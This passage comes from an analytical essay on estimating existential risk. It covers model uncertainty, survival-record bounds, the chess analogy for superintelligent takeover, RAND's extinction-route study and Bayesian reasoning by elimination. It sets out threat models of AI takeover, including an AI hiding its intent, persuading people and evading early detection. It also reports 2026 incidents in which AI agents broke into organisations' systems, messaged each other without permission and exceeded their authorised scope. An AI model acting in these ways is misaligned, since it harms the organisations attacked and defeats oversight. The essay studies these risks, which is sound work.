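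| Risk if the analysis is wrong | Overall risk |
|---|---|
| 10% | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 1% | about 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.1% | about 1 in 91,000 |
| 0.01% | about 1 in 500,000 |

The last row uses the base rate from species lifespans, 1 in 10,000 per century, which is roughly where Thorstad starts. With that base rate, a 1% chance of error only doubles a one-in-a-million risk. The disagreement over priors is now a disagreement over the value of one term in the formula.

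Even so, the formula poses some difficulty for Thorstad. If he allowed a 5% chance that his reasoning is wrong, and a 10% risk in that case, his total would rise from about 1 in 600 to about 1 in 150. To avoid this increase, he would have to show that the risk would be low even if his arguments failed, and the objection to other people's mechanisms does not show this.

Allowing for model uncertainty reliably raises only very small estimates, because almost any other value is higher. Ord and colleagues note that the effect reverses for very high estimates, so someone with a 99% credence in doom should lower it. Middling estimates can move either way, so model uncertainty gives no general reason to raise an estimate such as Ord's 1 in 10 for AI. It does give a reason not to let the total for the well-studied hazards shrink to almost nothing.

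Researchers can reduce the doubt by adding independent arguments. In the invented example, a second analysis with its own 1% chance of error would leave a 1 in 10,000 chance that both are wrong. If the risk in that case is still 10%, the total drops from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 90,000. Physicists did something like this for the Large Hadron Collider. Giddings and Mangano argued that any black hole it made would evaporate. They also argued that one that didn't evaporate would probably keep its electric charge, and that it would have to lose that charge to be dangerous. Their third argument was that dangerous black holes would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. Researchers can't add arguments in this way for the unforeseen row, because it has no specific hazard to analyse.

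Ord and colleagues also answer the objection that their argument would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil will not end the world. They reply that without a plausible mechanism, holding on to the pencil seems just as likely to end the world, so the two possibilities cancel out. They add that their own paper may be wrong. If a report's estimate is one in a billion and their method raises it to one in a million, a reader with only 10% confidence in the method should still put the risk near one in ten million.

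In the interview, Koehler put a version of the pencil worry to Ord. If uncertainty makes a hazard more alarming, then causes nobody has thought of should be the most alarming, and concern has no limit. Ord agreed that someone could raise that objection. He said he would be much less worried about AI without specific arguments that it could displace humanity. By that standard, the estimate for unforeseen risks also needs a positive reason, and the only one given is that people have kept discovering new ways to do enormous harm.

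### Why smaller disasters have not come first

One reader of Ord's estimates objected on the basis of evidence instead of priors. If unforeseen hazards have about a 3% chance of ending humanity this century, smaller versions that kill perhaps a tenth of the population should be much more common. Wars and natural pandemics follow this pattern. Most wars kill comparatively few people, a few have killed roughly a tenth of the population of the countries involved, and none has killed everyone. Yet no unforeseen hazard has killed hundreds of millions of people.

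Ord's defenders reply that most of the unforeseen risk comes from technologies that do not exist yet and so have not been able to cause disasters of any size. Nuclear weapons, for example, could not have caused even small disasters in 1900. The reply is correct, but the objection still applies to hazards that are already possible and unnoticed. So most of Ord's 1 in 30 has to come from technologies that people will invent, spread and turn into a threat to everyone before the century ends.

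Some hazards may also lack smaller versions. If a physics experiment could set off a change in the vacuum of space, it would destroy everything or nothing. Hazards that produce small disasters tend to get named, so an unnamed hazard is more likely to be one without small versions. But the absence of small disasters from unknown causes also makes it less likely that there is an unnamed hazard at all. In an invented example, someone thinks there is a 10% chance of a hidden hazard that has small versions, a 10% chance of one without them, and an 80% chance of neither. If the first kind would have had a 90% chance of causing a small disaster by now, the absence of one should lower the total credence in a hidden hazard from 20% to about 12%. About nine-tenths of that 12% would be credence in a hazard without small versions.

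New technologies can also give warning. The first atomic bombs could not have killed everyone. Two cities were destroyed, and many tests and several crises followed, before the arsenals peaked. A hazard that develops like this gives people time to respond. *Extinction of the human species* points out that, to cause extinction, it would also have to outpace people's ability to learn about it and respond. An invention that appears late in the century has little time to do that.

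### What long survival can and cannot bound

Ord keeps his estimates of natural risk low because humanity has survived for so long, and Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculate how tightly that record limits the risk. They assume a constant yearly extinction rate μ, so the chance of surviving t years is e^(−μt). Fossils show that *Homo sapiens* has lasted at least 200,000 years. If the yearly rate were about 1 in 14,000, the chance of surviving that long would be one in a million, so the true rate is almost certainly lower. If the rate were 1 in 87,000, the chance would be about one in ten, so the true rate is probably lower than that. Counting from the origin of the genus *Homo*, two million years ago, lowers the probable limit to 1 in 870,000. Over a century, the two probable limits are about 1 in 870 and 1 in 8,700 for all natural hazards together.

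Only survivors can do this calculation, which may bias it. A species that needed 200,000 years to develop science would always find a long record behind it, even if its survival had been very unlikely. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues modelled several ways humans might have become able to study their own past. If that ability arose by chance at a constant rate, correcting for the bias changed the limits by less than a factor of two, because in a very dangerous world most survivors would have developed the ability early and would see a short record. The argument fails only if developing it early was almost impossible. They doubt that it was, since some people in Africa were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia. The limits also agree with extinction rates for mammals and with how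 long other human species lasted.

Modern travel might spread a natural disease further than before, which would break the assumption that natural risk has not risen, but the record is still useful in such cases. For natural disease to carry more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction each year, modern conditions would need to have multiplied the old risk by at least 14, and perhaps by 870.

The same formula puts almost no limit on the risk from new hazards. People have lived with nuclear weapons for 81 years. By the one-in-ten standard, that record rules out only yearly rates above about 2.8%, and a rate of 2.8% a year would make catastrophe about 94% likely over a century. For a technology that nobody has built, t is zero, so e^(−μt) equals 1 whatever the rate. Humanity's survival so far is therefore as consistent with a 1 in 30 risk from such technologies as with a one in a million risk.

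## Predicting AI catastrophe without knowing the route

Artificial intelligence is also too new for humanity's survival record to set an upper limit on its risk. Unlike the hazards in Ord's unforeseen row, it is a known hazard, and people can study early versions of it. But nobody can say in detail how a superintelligence would defeat humanity. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the co-founder and the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think this gap does little to weaken the case for worry, because they believe people can be confident of losing to a superintelligence without knowing how, much as a weak chess player can be confident of losing to a strong one.

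### Knowing the result but not the moves

Yudkowsky worked out the reasoning in *Belief in Intelligence*, a blog post from October 2008. He does not know what moves Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, would make in a given game, and he cannot tell Kasparov's play from that of a lesser grandmaster, whom he calls Mr. G. He would guess the same next move for both men, whichever looked best to him. His belief that Kasparov is the better player therefore doesn't help him predict the moves, but it does lead him to expect that the game will end in a position Kasparov has won. The belief is testable because Kasparov could lose.

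His second example is a friend driving him to the airport through a city he does not know. Yudkowsky cannot predict any of the turns, but he is confident enough of arriving to rely on the ride when he has a flight to catch. His prediction would be the same if the friend lived in another district and took an entirely different route. People usually predict by working forward from the present, as astronomers do with planets, but here Yudkowsky skips the intermediate steps and relies on what he knows about the driver. In *Expected Creative Surprises*, another 2008 post, he described "a weird balance between the unpredictability of actions and the predictability of outcomes".

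When LessWrong reran *Belief in Intelligence*, a reader objected that there is nothing special about predicting an outcome without predicting the steps. Nobody can predict one toss of a fair coin, but anyone can predict that many tosses will come out close to half heads. The objection is right that such predictions are common, and it counts against any rule that a forecast without a mechanism is worthless. But predicting that a driver will reach a destination works differently, because the driver will look for another road if one is closed, whereas nothing steers coin tosses toward 50%. Yudkowsky's argument is about systems that respond to obstacles, which is why he would expect a superintelligence to get past a safeguard he had not seen it face.

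Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability*, an encyclopedia entry on a related idea, explains why people can't specify the steps in advance. Anyone who could always predict the chess computer Deep Blue's moves could play at least as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. By the same reasoning, people should expect to be unable to describe a superintelligence's winning plan, if it has one. The lack of a description is therefore only weak evidence either way, as with the pandemic arguments that specialists keep secret. Confidence in the prediction has to come from what people know about the superintelligence itself.

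### How the 2025 book uses its own scenario

Yudkowsky and Soares made their full case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025), which separates easy calls about the future from hard ones. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), their easy call is that building superhuman AI leads by default to losing control of it, with consequences bad enough to threaten humanity's survival. The order of events and the technology involved are hard calls.

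According to Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, the first part of Yudkowsky and Soares's book gives the basic argument, the second tells a story about one way the disaster might happen, and the third discusses what to do. The story follows a fictional AI called Sable and includes a global pandemic. In the book's online supplement, *Resources for Part II*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that the scenario "isn't a prediction". They explain that each plot choice may look plausible alone, but a few such choices together make the whole path very unlikely. For example, a story with ten independent choices, each with an 80% chance of being right, would have about an 11% chance of being right throughout.

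Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think human extinction is more likely than any one path to it because many paths lead there. To illustrate this, their story in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* offers several options at some points, all of which end badly. But they chose the options, and a sceptic could write a version in which an engineer notices something odd in the second week and shuts the system down. Nothing in the story shows that this version is less likely, so the story helps a reader picture the claim without adding evidence for it. AI in Context, which adapted the story for video, notes in *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that Sable, the story's AI, starts with several abilities that the most powerful existing models lack, although these could plausibly arrive within a few years. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* criticises the book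 for relying on parables where it should have evidence.

Researchers who model other AI risks in detail have noticed the same gap. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) includes a diagram of a sudden loss of control, in which the last step is simply that a misaligned and competent AI carries out plans that lead to human extinction. The paper's explanation is that people who worry about this outcome focus on the earlier steps, because stopping anyone from building a superintelligence, or making sure that it shares human preferences, would make the last step irrelevant. That is a sensible way to divide the work of prevention, but it means that few people have examined whether the last step would succeed, and a probability estimate depends on that.

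### What the inference needs

Yudkowsky states what he has to know before he gets into the car. His friend must want him to catch the flight, must be a good enough planner, and must know enough about the city. Applied to a superintelligence and a takeover of the world, the argument needs these conditions:

- **Skill:** somebody builds a system far better than people at planning.
- **Transfer:** its skill extends to gaining power in the real world, against people who resist.
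- **Reward:** skill counts for enough in that contest to outweigh humanity's other advantages.
- **Conflict:** the system's aims are ones that it can best achieve at humanity's expense.

The chance of catastrophe by this route is the chance of the first condition, times the chance of the second given the first, and so on. The book's title takes the first condition as given and says that everyone dies. If that means a 95% chance, the other three conditions need to average about 98% each. Ord gave a 20% chance that humanity loses control of its future if someone builds a superintelligence, which requires the three to average only about 58%. The chess argument could therefore support something like Ord's figure and still fall well short of the book's.

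### Chess has ratings and takeover has none

Confidence about chess comes from a great many recorded games. Players have ratings calculated from their results, and if one player's rating is D points below another's, the weaker player's expected score is

1 / (1 + 10^(D/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. titotal, in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, used this to estimate an amateur's chances. The blogger has a rating of about 1,100 and the chess program Stockfish 14 has one of about 3,549, which makes the expected score roughly one in 1.3 million. Kasparov is a safe bet for the same reason. Yudkowsky does not need to follow the game, because other people have already measured how good Kasparov is.

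No such measurement exists for taking over a world of eight billion people, so nobody can say how many points ahead a superintelligence would be or whether the formula would hold. Yudkowsky and Soares have to argue from general intelligence, as Ord does with his blackbirds and orangutans, and that comparison includes only one species that came to dominate the others, humans.

The second condition, transfer, fails for chess programs. In Arbital's example, a novice cannot imagine everything a strong program might do on the board, but knows it will not reach out and tip the board over. The novice could not be so sure about a system that could act in the wider world. A superintelligence would, by definition, presumably excel at strategy, persuasion and engineering too. But defining it that way moves the doubt about transfer into the first condition, that such a system will exist, which Ord gave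 a 50% chance this century.

The Intrinsic Perspective's *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario* argues that a superintelligence may not be coherent. Evolution produces specialists, because getting better at one thing tends to make an organism worse at others, so the essay predicts a "tangled bank" of separate programs that each do one job, such as filtering spam or landing planes. That looks less likely than it once did. AI Frontiers noted that by September 2025 general systems were already drafting legal briefs, solving advanced mathematics problems and diagnosing illness at expert level. This is evidence that skill can spread across intellectual tasks, but it is weaker evidence about contests against opponents who are trying to win, and weaker still about contests that involve factories, power supplies and armies.

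### Handicaps, luck and logistics

Even a real and general advantage in skill may not be enough. To test this, titotal played Stockfish with some of its pieces removed. The first row of the table comes from the rating formula, and the others come from the games.

| Pieces Stockfish started without | titotal's material advantage | titotal's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | about 1 in 1.3 million |
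| A rook | 14% | about 2% |
| Two bishops | 18% | about 50% |
| A queen | 30% | about 90% |

The tests were small, with ten games played without the queen, about fifty without the rook, and apparently only a few without the bishops. Still, it is clear that a player with almost no chance on equal terms wins easily with an extra queen. People also find it hard to guess in advance how much a handicap is worth. A forum post called *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* puts a missing queen at about 2,000 rating points. On that estimate, titotal should have scored about one in fourteen, but he scored nine in ten.

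titotal draws the conclusion that a superintelligence would not obviously win. If people discovered a hostile system early, it might face all the world's armies while still depending on humans for electricity and hardware. The blogger does not claim that a 30% advantage would be enough, since generals have won battles while heavily outnumbered, and real conflicts allow secrecy, new weapons and betrayal, all of which favour the cleverer side.

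The experiment also contains evidence for the other side. Two bishops are worth only one point more than a rook, yet the win rate against Stockfish rose from 2% when it played without a rook to 50% when it played without two bishops. A rook starts in the corner and usually comes into play late, and by then Stockfish had often won back the missing material. Armies and money would be similarly useless to people who did not know that a contest had begun. A commenter on the post objected that a hostile system would not reveal itself when it was weakest, and that detecting deceit is itself a contest of intelligence.

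Handicaps also help only players who know how to use them. titotal quotes the grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who thinks a missing knight is worth about 1,000 rating points to a very strong player and perhaps 50 to an average eight-year-old, because a child soon loses a piece anyway. As a child, titotal lost to a skilled father who played without his queen. Almost the whole question is whether humanity would play a superintelligence like the strong player or like the child, and we can't learn that from chess.

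Another reason to think the games understate what skill can do is that Stockfish looks for the best move against strong replies, while a human expert could set traps that suit a particular weak opponent. For this reason, titotal suspects that a grandmaster might do better than Stockfish when starting without a rook. A system that understood people well could set similar traps for them.

Luck also limits how often skill wins. If a coin toss decides 40% of games and the better player wins the rest, even a perfect player wins only 80% of the time. The Intrinsic Perspective argues that the real world is mostly like this, and that an AI unable to predict next week's weather would struggle to conquer the planet. A commenter replied that nobody needs to predict the weather if the plan works in any weather. The number of attempts matters too. A plan with a 10% chance of success would succeed at least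 once in ten independent tries about 65% of the time. This makes the large assumption that a failed attempt would not lead people to shut the system down or improve their defences.

Planning also cannot remove some limits. Chips need power, and experiments take time. The Intrinsic Perspective adds that nobody can cure cancer by thinking, without data. *Resources for Chapter 6*, the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's chapter "We'd Lose", lists one form of this objection, that even a superintelligence cannot break the laws of physics, among the questions the chapter takes up. But the laws of physics allow many things that nobody has yet built. The harder issue is how fast a system could build them, whose factories it would use, and whether it could do so before anyone objected.

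Another commenter on The Intrinsic Perspective thought it more likely that humans would hand over decisions, and much of the work of carrying them out, until they could no longer manage without the machines. The system would then not have to outplay anybody, because the human side would have given up its extra queen before the game started.

### RAND's attempt to describe a route

In May 2025 RAND, an American policy institute known for its work on nuclear strategy, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. The report examined whether AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to, much as a chess player can count an opponent's pieces without being able to list their moves. Its lead author, Michael Vermeer, described the work in a Scientific American article, *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* He and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, started from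 the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, and then tried to disprove it. They did not count a collapse of civilisation with survivors as extinction.

Vermeer's team considered nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and deliberate heating of the climate as means an AI might use to cause extinction. They found nuclear weapons the least dangerous. Firing all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads would be cataclysmic, but there are too few to irradiate all usable farmland, and the team thought that even a nuclear winter would most likely leave survivors. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* quotes the report's conclusion that the team "could find no plausible way" for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons.

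The team could not dismiss the other two. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually restore the species. A combination of pathogens might come closer to killing everyone, but an AI would still have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. The team could not determine whether this was a likely extinction risk, but could not rule it out.

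The team found that ordinary global warming would not be enough to cause extinction because people could move, even to the poles. However, some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide, and Vermeer estimates that a few hundred megatons of them would leave no habitable place on Earth. That is less than the mass of plastic people make in a year. The report calls this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis", but adds that it is unclear how AI might be instrumental in causing it.

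According to Vermeer, an AI would need four things in every case, and would fail without any one of them:

- the objective of causing extinction;
- control over the physical systems that create the threat;
- the ability to persuade people to help it and to hide what it is doing;
- the ability to keep operating without human maintainers.

The last is a problem for any plan that kills quickly, because the power stations and data centres the AI depends on would stop running once enough people had died. An AI might avoid this by waiting until machines could do the maintenance, but that would take longer and give people more time to notice.

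The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns on these dangers, replied in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* that the RAND team had given no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to three methods, and had in effect tried to predict the thinking of something much cleverer than themselves. Yudkowsky could say the same of an amateur chess player who lists three ways Kasparov might attack. A commenter answered that anyone who believes in a fourth method ought to name one.

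The criticism applies less to some of RAND's findings than to others. The number of warheads and the spread of the human population limit any planner that relies on the existing arsenal, however clever it is. Because of those limits, we can judge the nuclear route improbable without guessing what an AI would choose to do. But they give no information about routes the team did not list, and the report gave no probability for the two routes it left open. So the study lowers the estimate for the nuclear route, but the total still depends mostly on the reader's views about the other routes.

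The Observatory's other objection is stronger. It points out that conquerors rarely kill everyone because they do not have to. The German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940 killed about 1,150 people, and the Netherlands, with nine million inhabitants, surrendered. An AI that had gained control similarly could then cause extinction by any means and over any length of time. The example is weaker than it looks, because a large German army was already in the country and Allied armies ended the occupation five years later. A victorious AI would have no outside power to fear, but it would first need an equivalent of the German army.

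The distinction matters more to Ord's estimate than the example does, because his definition includes a permanent loss of control with everybody still alive, which RAND deliberately left out. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also examines what separates a severe but recoverable disaster from a permanent loss of human agency, and why safeguards might fail to prevent either. It describes pathways and barriers but gives no probability, so readers who want one for the last step have to estimate it themselves.

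### Whether the system's aims conflict with ours

Yudkowsky can predict Kasparov's result because he knows that Kasparov wants to win. If Kasparov had decided to lose on purpose, his skill would make a loss nearly certain. Similarly, the airport prediction fails if the friend has secretly decided to go fishing. People can infer from a system's great skill that it will probably get what it wants, but they have to learn what it wants in some other way.

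Yudkowsky and Soares do not claim to know what a superintelligence would want. They argue that training gives developers only loose control over a system's goals, and that hardly any goals would be best achieved by leaving humans alive and in charge of the planet's resources. If they are right, nearly any goal would lead to the same result. Formal theorems about power-seeking were meant to support this part of the case, but Thorstad disputes that they do. The chess analogy does not help here. Only one chess player can win, so the rules put the players in conflict, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares have to establish that humans and AI would be in conflict.

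RAND's first requirement is intent, because Vermeer's team thought extinction implausible unless somebody intended it. Yudkowsky and Soares don't require intent, since they think humans could die as a side effect of some other project, as animals do when people clear a forest to build on it. RAND's three routes need deliberate effort to reach the last survivors, so the team's conclusion may hold for those routes but fail for a system that slowly took over the land and energy people need.

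### What the incidents of 2025 and 2026 add

Vermeer notes that by 2025 developers had observed AI systems capable of scheming and deception. In 2026 there was also evidence from what systems had actually done. In July, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* in August. It reported that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been exchanging messages without permission, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

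In July 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed that three of its systems had broken into three real organisations during tests, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). In September, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI had put off releasing a model that did not reliably stay within its authorised scope.

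These cases strengthen the claim that capable systems may pursue a goal in ways their makers did not authorise, but they do not show hostility to people. METR judged that the agents in the Hugging Face case were mainly trying to understand how the test was being scored. Anthropic had set up its tests wrongly, so it is hard to say how much of its systems' behaviour reflected their aims rather than the mistake. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument does not require hostility, only systems that pursue a goal and treat human boundaries as obstacles. The Hugging Face attack looks like a small example of that.

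Two of RAND's other requirements gained some support. The agents got into real computer systems, which is a first step towards controlling the machinery attached to them, though far short of running a chemical plant. The incidents also weaken the assumption behind titotal's optimistic case, that people would catch a rogue system early. OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its agents had probably carried out an attack that began on 11 July, and by then Hugging Face had made the attack public. Anthropic's breaches went back to April. However, people did find out, and OpenAI moved to contain its agents once it knew.

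The remaining requirement is that a system keep itself running after the people who maintain it are gone. Breaking into an organisation's computers does not show that an AI could repair a power station, and the agents in these cases ran on machines that humans owned, cooled and powered.

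## What ruling out known causes does to the remaining risk

RAND's team could not find a way for nuclear weapons to kill everyone, and researchers had already reached similar conclusions about asteroids, supervolcanoes and ordinary climate change. Engineered pandemics and AI have not been ruled out. In their 2025 interview with Thorstad, Pierson and Gibert asked how ruling out some hazards should change a person's estimate of the risk from the rest. The estimate could rise, fall or stay the same, and each answer is right under some assumptions.

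### The preface paradox

In the preface paradox, a careful author believes every sentence in a book but admits in the preface that some mistakes surely remain. Most of the puzzle goes away if we replace beliefs with credences. If a book has 5,000 sentences and each has an independent 99.9% chance of being correct, the chance that all of them are correct is 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. The author can therefore be very sure of each sentence and almost certain that at least one is wrong.

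Gibert imagined an author who rechecks the first 50 of the 5,000 sentences, finds no mistakes, and becomes more suspicious of the rest because there must be a mistake somewhere. She thought this was a strange way to reason, and wondered whether people who worry more about AI after ruling out asteroids are doing the same thing. Thorstad thought they were. He believes of each second that it won't be his last, though he knows that one of them will be, and nobody deals with that puzzle by deciding that a particular second must be the last.

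He gave a different answer for a book of 50 sentences in which the author has checked 49 and found them true. If the author already knows that one of the 50 is false, the checks are very good evidence that the last sentence is the false one. Without that knowledge, they give no reason to suspect it. Thorstad applied the same rule to existential risk. Someone who assumes that the risk this century is high, and then rules out every cause that researchers can examine, should conclude that the danger lies in the causes they can't examine. Someone who doesn't assume this has learned that the risk is low, and should lower their estimates, "maybe even lower than they started".

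Gibert pointed out that authors have a separate reason to expect mistakes, presumably that long books nearly always contain some. She saw no separate reason to expect a catastrophe, only the evidence about each hazard. Thorstad agreed, and added that although there is very good evidence that some event will eventually end humanity, this does not mean the event is on anyone's list of ten.

Detectives also reason by elimination, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* gives a careful version of their rule. If rigorous evidence makes every credible alternative to a hypothesis highly unlikely by comparison, the remaining hypothesis is very probably true, however implausible it seemed at first. A detective can use the rule because the murder has already happened, so someone must have committed it. An existential catastrophe has not happened, so one credible alternative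 is that none of these hazards will end humanity. That alternative becomes more likely each time researchers rule out a hazard.

### Ten hazards, nine of them cleared

Suppose someone lists ten hazards and gives each a 2% chance of ending humanity this century, and researchers then prove that nine are harmless. This example shows what the estimate for the tenth depends on.

If the hazards are independent, the chance that at least one of them is lethal starts at

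1 − 0.98¹⁰ = 0.183, or about 18%.

Ruling out nine hazards leaves only the tenth, so the total risk falls by a factor of nine, to 1 − 0.98 = 2%. The probability of the tenth hazard does not change.

Suppose separate evidence keeps the total at 18% even after the researchers have ruled out nine of the hazards. The tenth then has to account for all of the risk, so its estimate rises from 2% to 18%.

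Evidence that can do this is rarer than it sounds. Imagine that a trusted source convinces someone, before any research, that there is an 18% chance that exactly one of the ten hazards is lethal. That comes to 1.8% each, with 82% for the possibility that none is. Nine clearances then leave 1.8% for the tenth hazard against 82% for none, and the tenth ends at

0.018 / (0.018 + 0.82) = 2.1%.

The 18% has not survived, although it came from a separate source, because clean results are also what researchers would find if no hazard were lethal. The same calculation with other starting points gives these results:

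| Starting credence that one of the ten is lethal | Credence in the tenth after nine clearances |
|---|---|
| 18% | 2.1% |
| 50% | 9.1% |
| 90% | 47% |
| 99% | 91% |
| 100% | 100% |

Ruling out nine of the ten hazards strongly implicates the last one only for someone who was already nearly certain that one of the ten was lethal. The total can also stay at 18% if a source that takes the nine clearances into account still supports that figure.

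The third possibility is that the hazards share a common factor, such as how fragile humanity is. Suppose there is a 50% chance that humanity is fragile, that each hazard is then 4% likely to be lethal, and that otherwise none of them is. Each hazard still starts at 0.5 × 0.04 = 2%. But each clearance is now a little evidence that humanity is not fragile. If it were, the chance of nine clean results would be 0.96⁹, or about 0.69, so the credence that humanity is fragile falls to

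(0.5 × 0.69) / (0.5 × 0.69 + 0.5) = 0.41.

The tenth hazard falls to 0.41 × 0.04, or about 1.6%, which is hardly a change.

A less likely but more deadly factor gives a very different answer. Let the chance that humanity is fragile be 5%, and let each hazard then be 40% likely to be lethal. Each still starts at 0.05 × 0.4 = 2%. Nine clean results would now be very surprising in a fragile world, since 0.6⁹ is about 0.01, and the credence in fragility falls to

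(0.05 × 0.01) / (0.05 × 0.01 + 0.95) = 0.0005.

The tenth hazard falls to 0.0005 × 0.4, or about 0.02%.

| How the ten hazards are related | Total before | Tenth hazard after |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 18% | 2% |
| Separate evidence holds the total | 18% | 18% |
| 50% chance of fragility, 4% lethality | 17% | 1.6% |
| 5% chance of fragility, 40% lethality | 5% | 0.02% |

In the last row, the total is only 5% before anyone has ruled out a hazard, although each hazard starts at 2% as in the other rows. Hazards with a strong common factor tend to be lethal together or not at all, so their probabilities overlap. Someone who thinks the factor is strong should therefore doubt the initial 18% total as well as the 2% that remains for the tenth hazard.

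### What each side has to show

In the last row, the tenth estimate falls by a factor of about 94, close to the factor of 100 between Ord's one in six and the 1 in 600 that Thorstad's remarks suggest. A strong enough common factor could therefore justify a cut of the size Thorstad wants. A weak one would justify only a smaller cut, and independent hazards would justify none.

Defenders of the high estimates do not always need separate evidence for the total risk. Ord's 1 in 10 for AI comes from an argument about AI. If that argument is sound and the hazards are independent, ruling out asteroids does not change his estimate. But anyone who infers from a high total that the remaining hazards must be dangerous does need separate evidence for that total.

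Pierson suggested surveys as a source of such evidence. Ordinary Americans and Chinese respondents have put the risk between 1 in 20 and 1 in 7, specialists have put it at about 1 in 20 this century, and forecasters with good records have put it at about 1 in 100. She asked whether Thorstad thought all these people were wrong, and he answered, "More or less." He said their answers were scattered widely, as he would expect from noise, and that a few large answers can dominate an average. If nine people say 1 in 10,000 and one says 20%, the average is about 2%. A median would avoid that problem, but the answers may not be separate evidence. If people reached their totals by adding up their worries about AI, pandemics and nuclear war, the surveys count the estimates for those causes a second time.

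Critics have to show that there is a common factor and that it is strong. Thorstad's comparison with the boy who cried wolf suggests that this factor could be the reliability of the people raising the alarm, rather than human fragility. But doubts about their reliability can lower an estimate only so far. Suppose there is a 5% chance that their way of spotting deadly hazards works. If it works, each hazard they name is 40% likely to be lethal. If it doesn't, each hazard has the same 0.1% chance of being lethal as it would without an alarm. Nine failed alarms then lower the tenth hazard's probability to about 0.12%. It would fall to 0.02% only if hazards had no chance of being lethal when the method doesn't work. Critics therefore still need an argument that the probability without an alarm is low.

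The remaining risk also depends on how many hazards have been ruled out. In the interview, Thorstad said everybody agrees about earthquakes, supervolcanoes, asteroids, climate change and nuclear war, but that pandemics were still in dispute. With five hazards ruled out instead of nine, the strong factor lowers the risk from the tenth hazard from 2% to about 0.16%.

Even five may be too many, because researchers cleared these hazards for different reasons. Astronomers lowered the estimate for asteroids mainly by plotting their orbits, but those orbits don't show whether people would survive an impact. Researchers cleared nuclear war and climate change because some people would probably survive them, which is evidence that humanity is hard to kill. If only those two count, the estimate for the tenth hazard falls to about 0.7%, roughly a third of where it started. How much this evidence applies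 to the tenth hazard also depends on what that hazard is, since being dispersed would protect people less against a system that searched for survivors. Determining whether past alarms failed for a shared reason requires historical evidence, not just arithmetic.

### Why a catch-all has no definite likelihood

Unlike the ten hazards in the example, those in Ord's unforeseen row have no names. Ruling out named hazards gives us almost no information about the unnamed ones unless the two groups share a common factor, and it is hard to say what would give us more.

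Bayes's theorem, the standard rule for changing credences in response to evidence, requires a prior and a likelihood for every hypothesis. The likelihood is the probability that the evidence would turn up if the hypothesis were true. The hypotheses also have to cover every possibility, so a list of named ones needs a catch-all. Abner Shimony, a physicist and philosopher, introduced the term. In *Rationality and Objectivity in Science*, the philosopher of science Wesley Salmon explains Shimony's view that, because science is difficult, people should give fairly low priors to the theories anyone has proposed and a fairly high prior to the catch-all, the possibility that nobody has yet thought of the right theory.

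Salmon's example is the nineteenth-century dispute over whether light consists of particles or waves. The physicist David Brewster found that a gas can absorb light of one precise colour while letting almost identical colours through. He thought the wave theory could not explain this, and he had no particle explanation either. Salmon writes that, with hindsight, the catch-all was looking very strong. The explanation came from twentieth-century physics, which nobody in the 1830s could have listed. Kyle Stanford, another philosopher of science, later used such cases to support a general argument he calls the problem of unconceived alternatives. He argues that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of theories that fitted their evidence as well as the ones they accepted, so today's scientists are probably failing in the same way.

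This history is a good reason to expect any list of hazards to be incomplete, but it does not show that ruling out the listed hazards makes an unlisted one likely. Some explanation of how light behaves must be true, so if both theories on the list are wrong, the truth must lie in the catch-all. But humanity need not end this century, so if every named hazard turns out to be harmless, most of the remaining probability goes to there being no catastrophe, and there is no special reason to assign it to the catch-all.

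The catch-all's likelihood is harder to estimate than its prior. In *The Appraisal of Theories*, Salmon (1990) calls the question "utterly intractable" because answering it would mean predicting the future history of science. Some ideas in the catch-all would make the evidence certain, others would make it impossible, and nobody can average over ideas that nobody has had. *G.A. Barnard* (2014), a blog post about the statistician of that name, gives the example of measuring the melting point of californium, a radioactive metal. Assuming the metal has a melting point, Bayes's theorem can turn a thermometer reading into probabilities for each possible value. But californium might turn straight into vapour, soften gradually like glass, or do something that nobody has listed, and no one can say how probable the reading would be in that last case.

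The effect on a calculation can be large. Suppose a scientist gives theory A a prior of 30%, theory B 20%, and the catch-all hypothesis that neither is true 50%. An experiment then produces a result that has an 80% chance of occurring if A is true and a 10% chance if B is true. The scientist's new credences also depend on the chance of the result if neither theory is true.

| Chance of the result if neither theory is true | Theory A | Theory B | Catch-all |
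|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 92% | 8% | 0% |
| 50% | 47% | 4% | 49% |
| 100% | 32% | 3% | 66% |

Theory A is twelve times as probable as theory B in every row. Salmon's solution is to use only this ratio. It does not depend on the catch-all's prior or likelihood, and it is all scientists need to choose between two theories.

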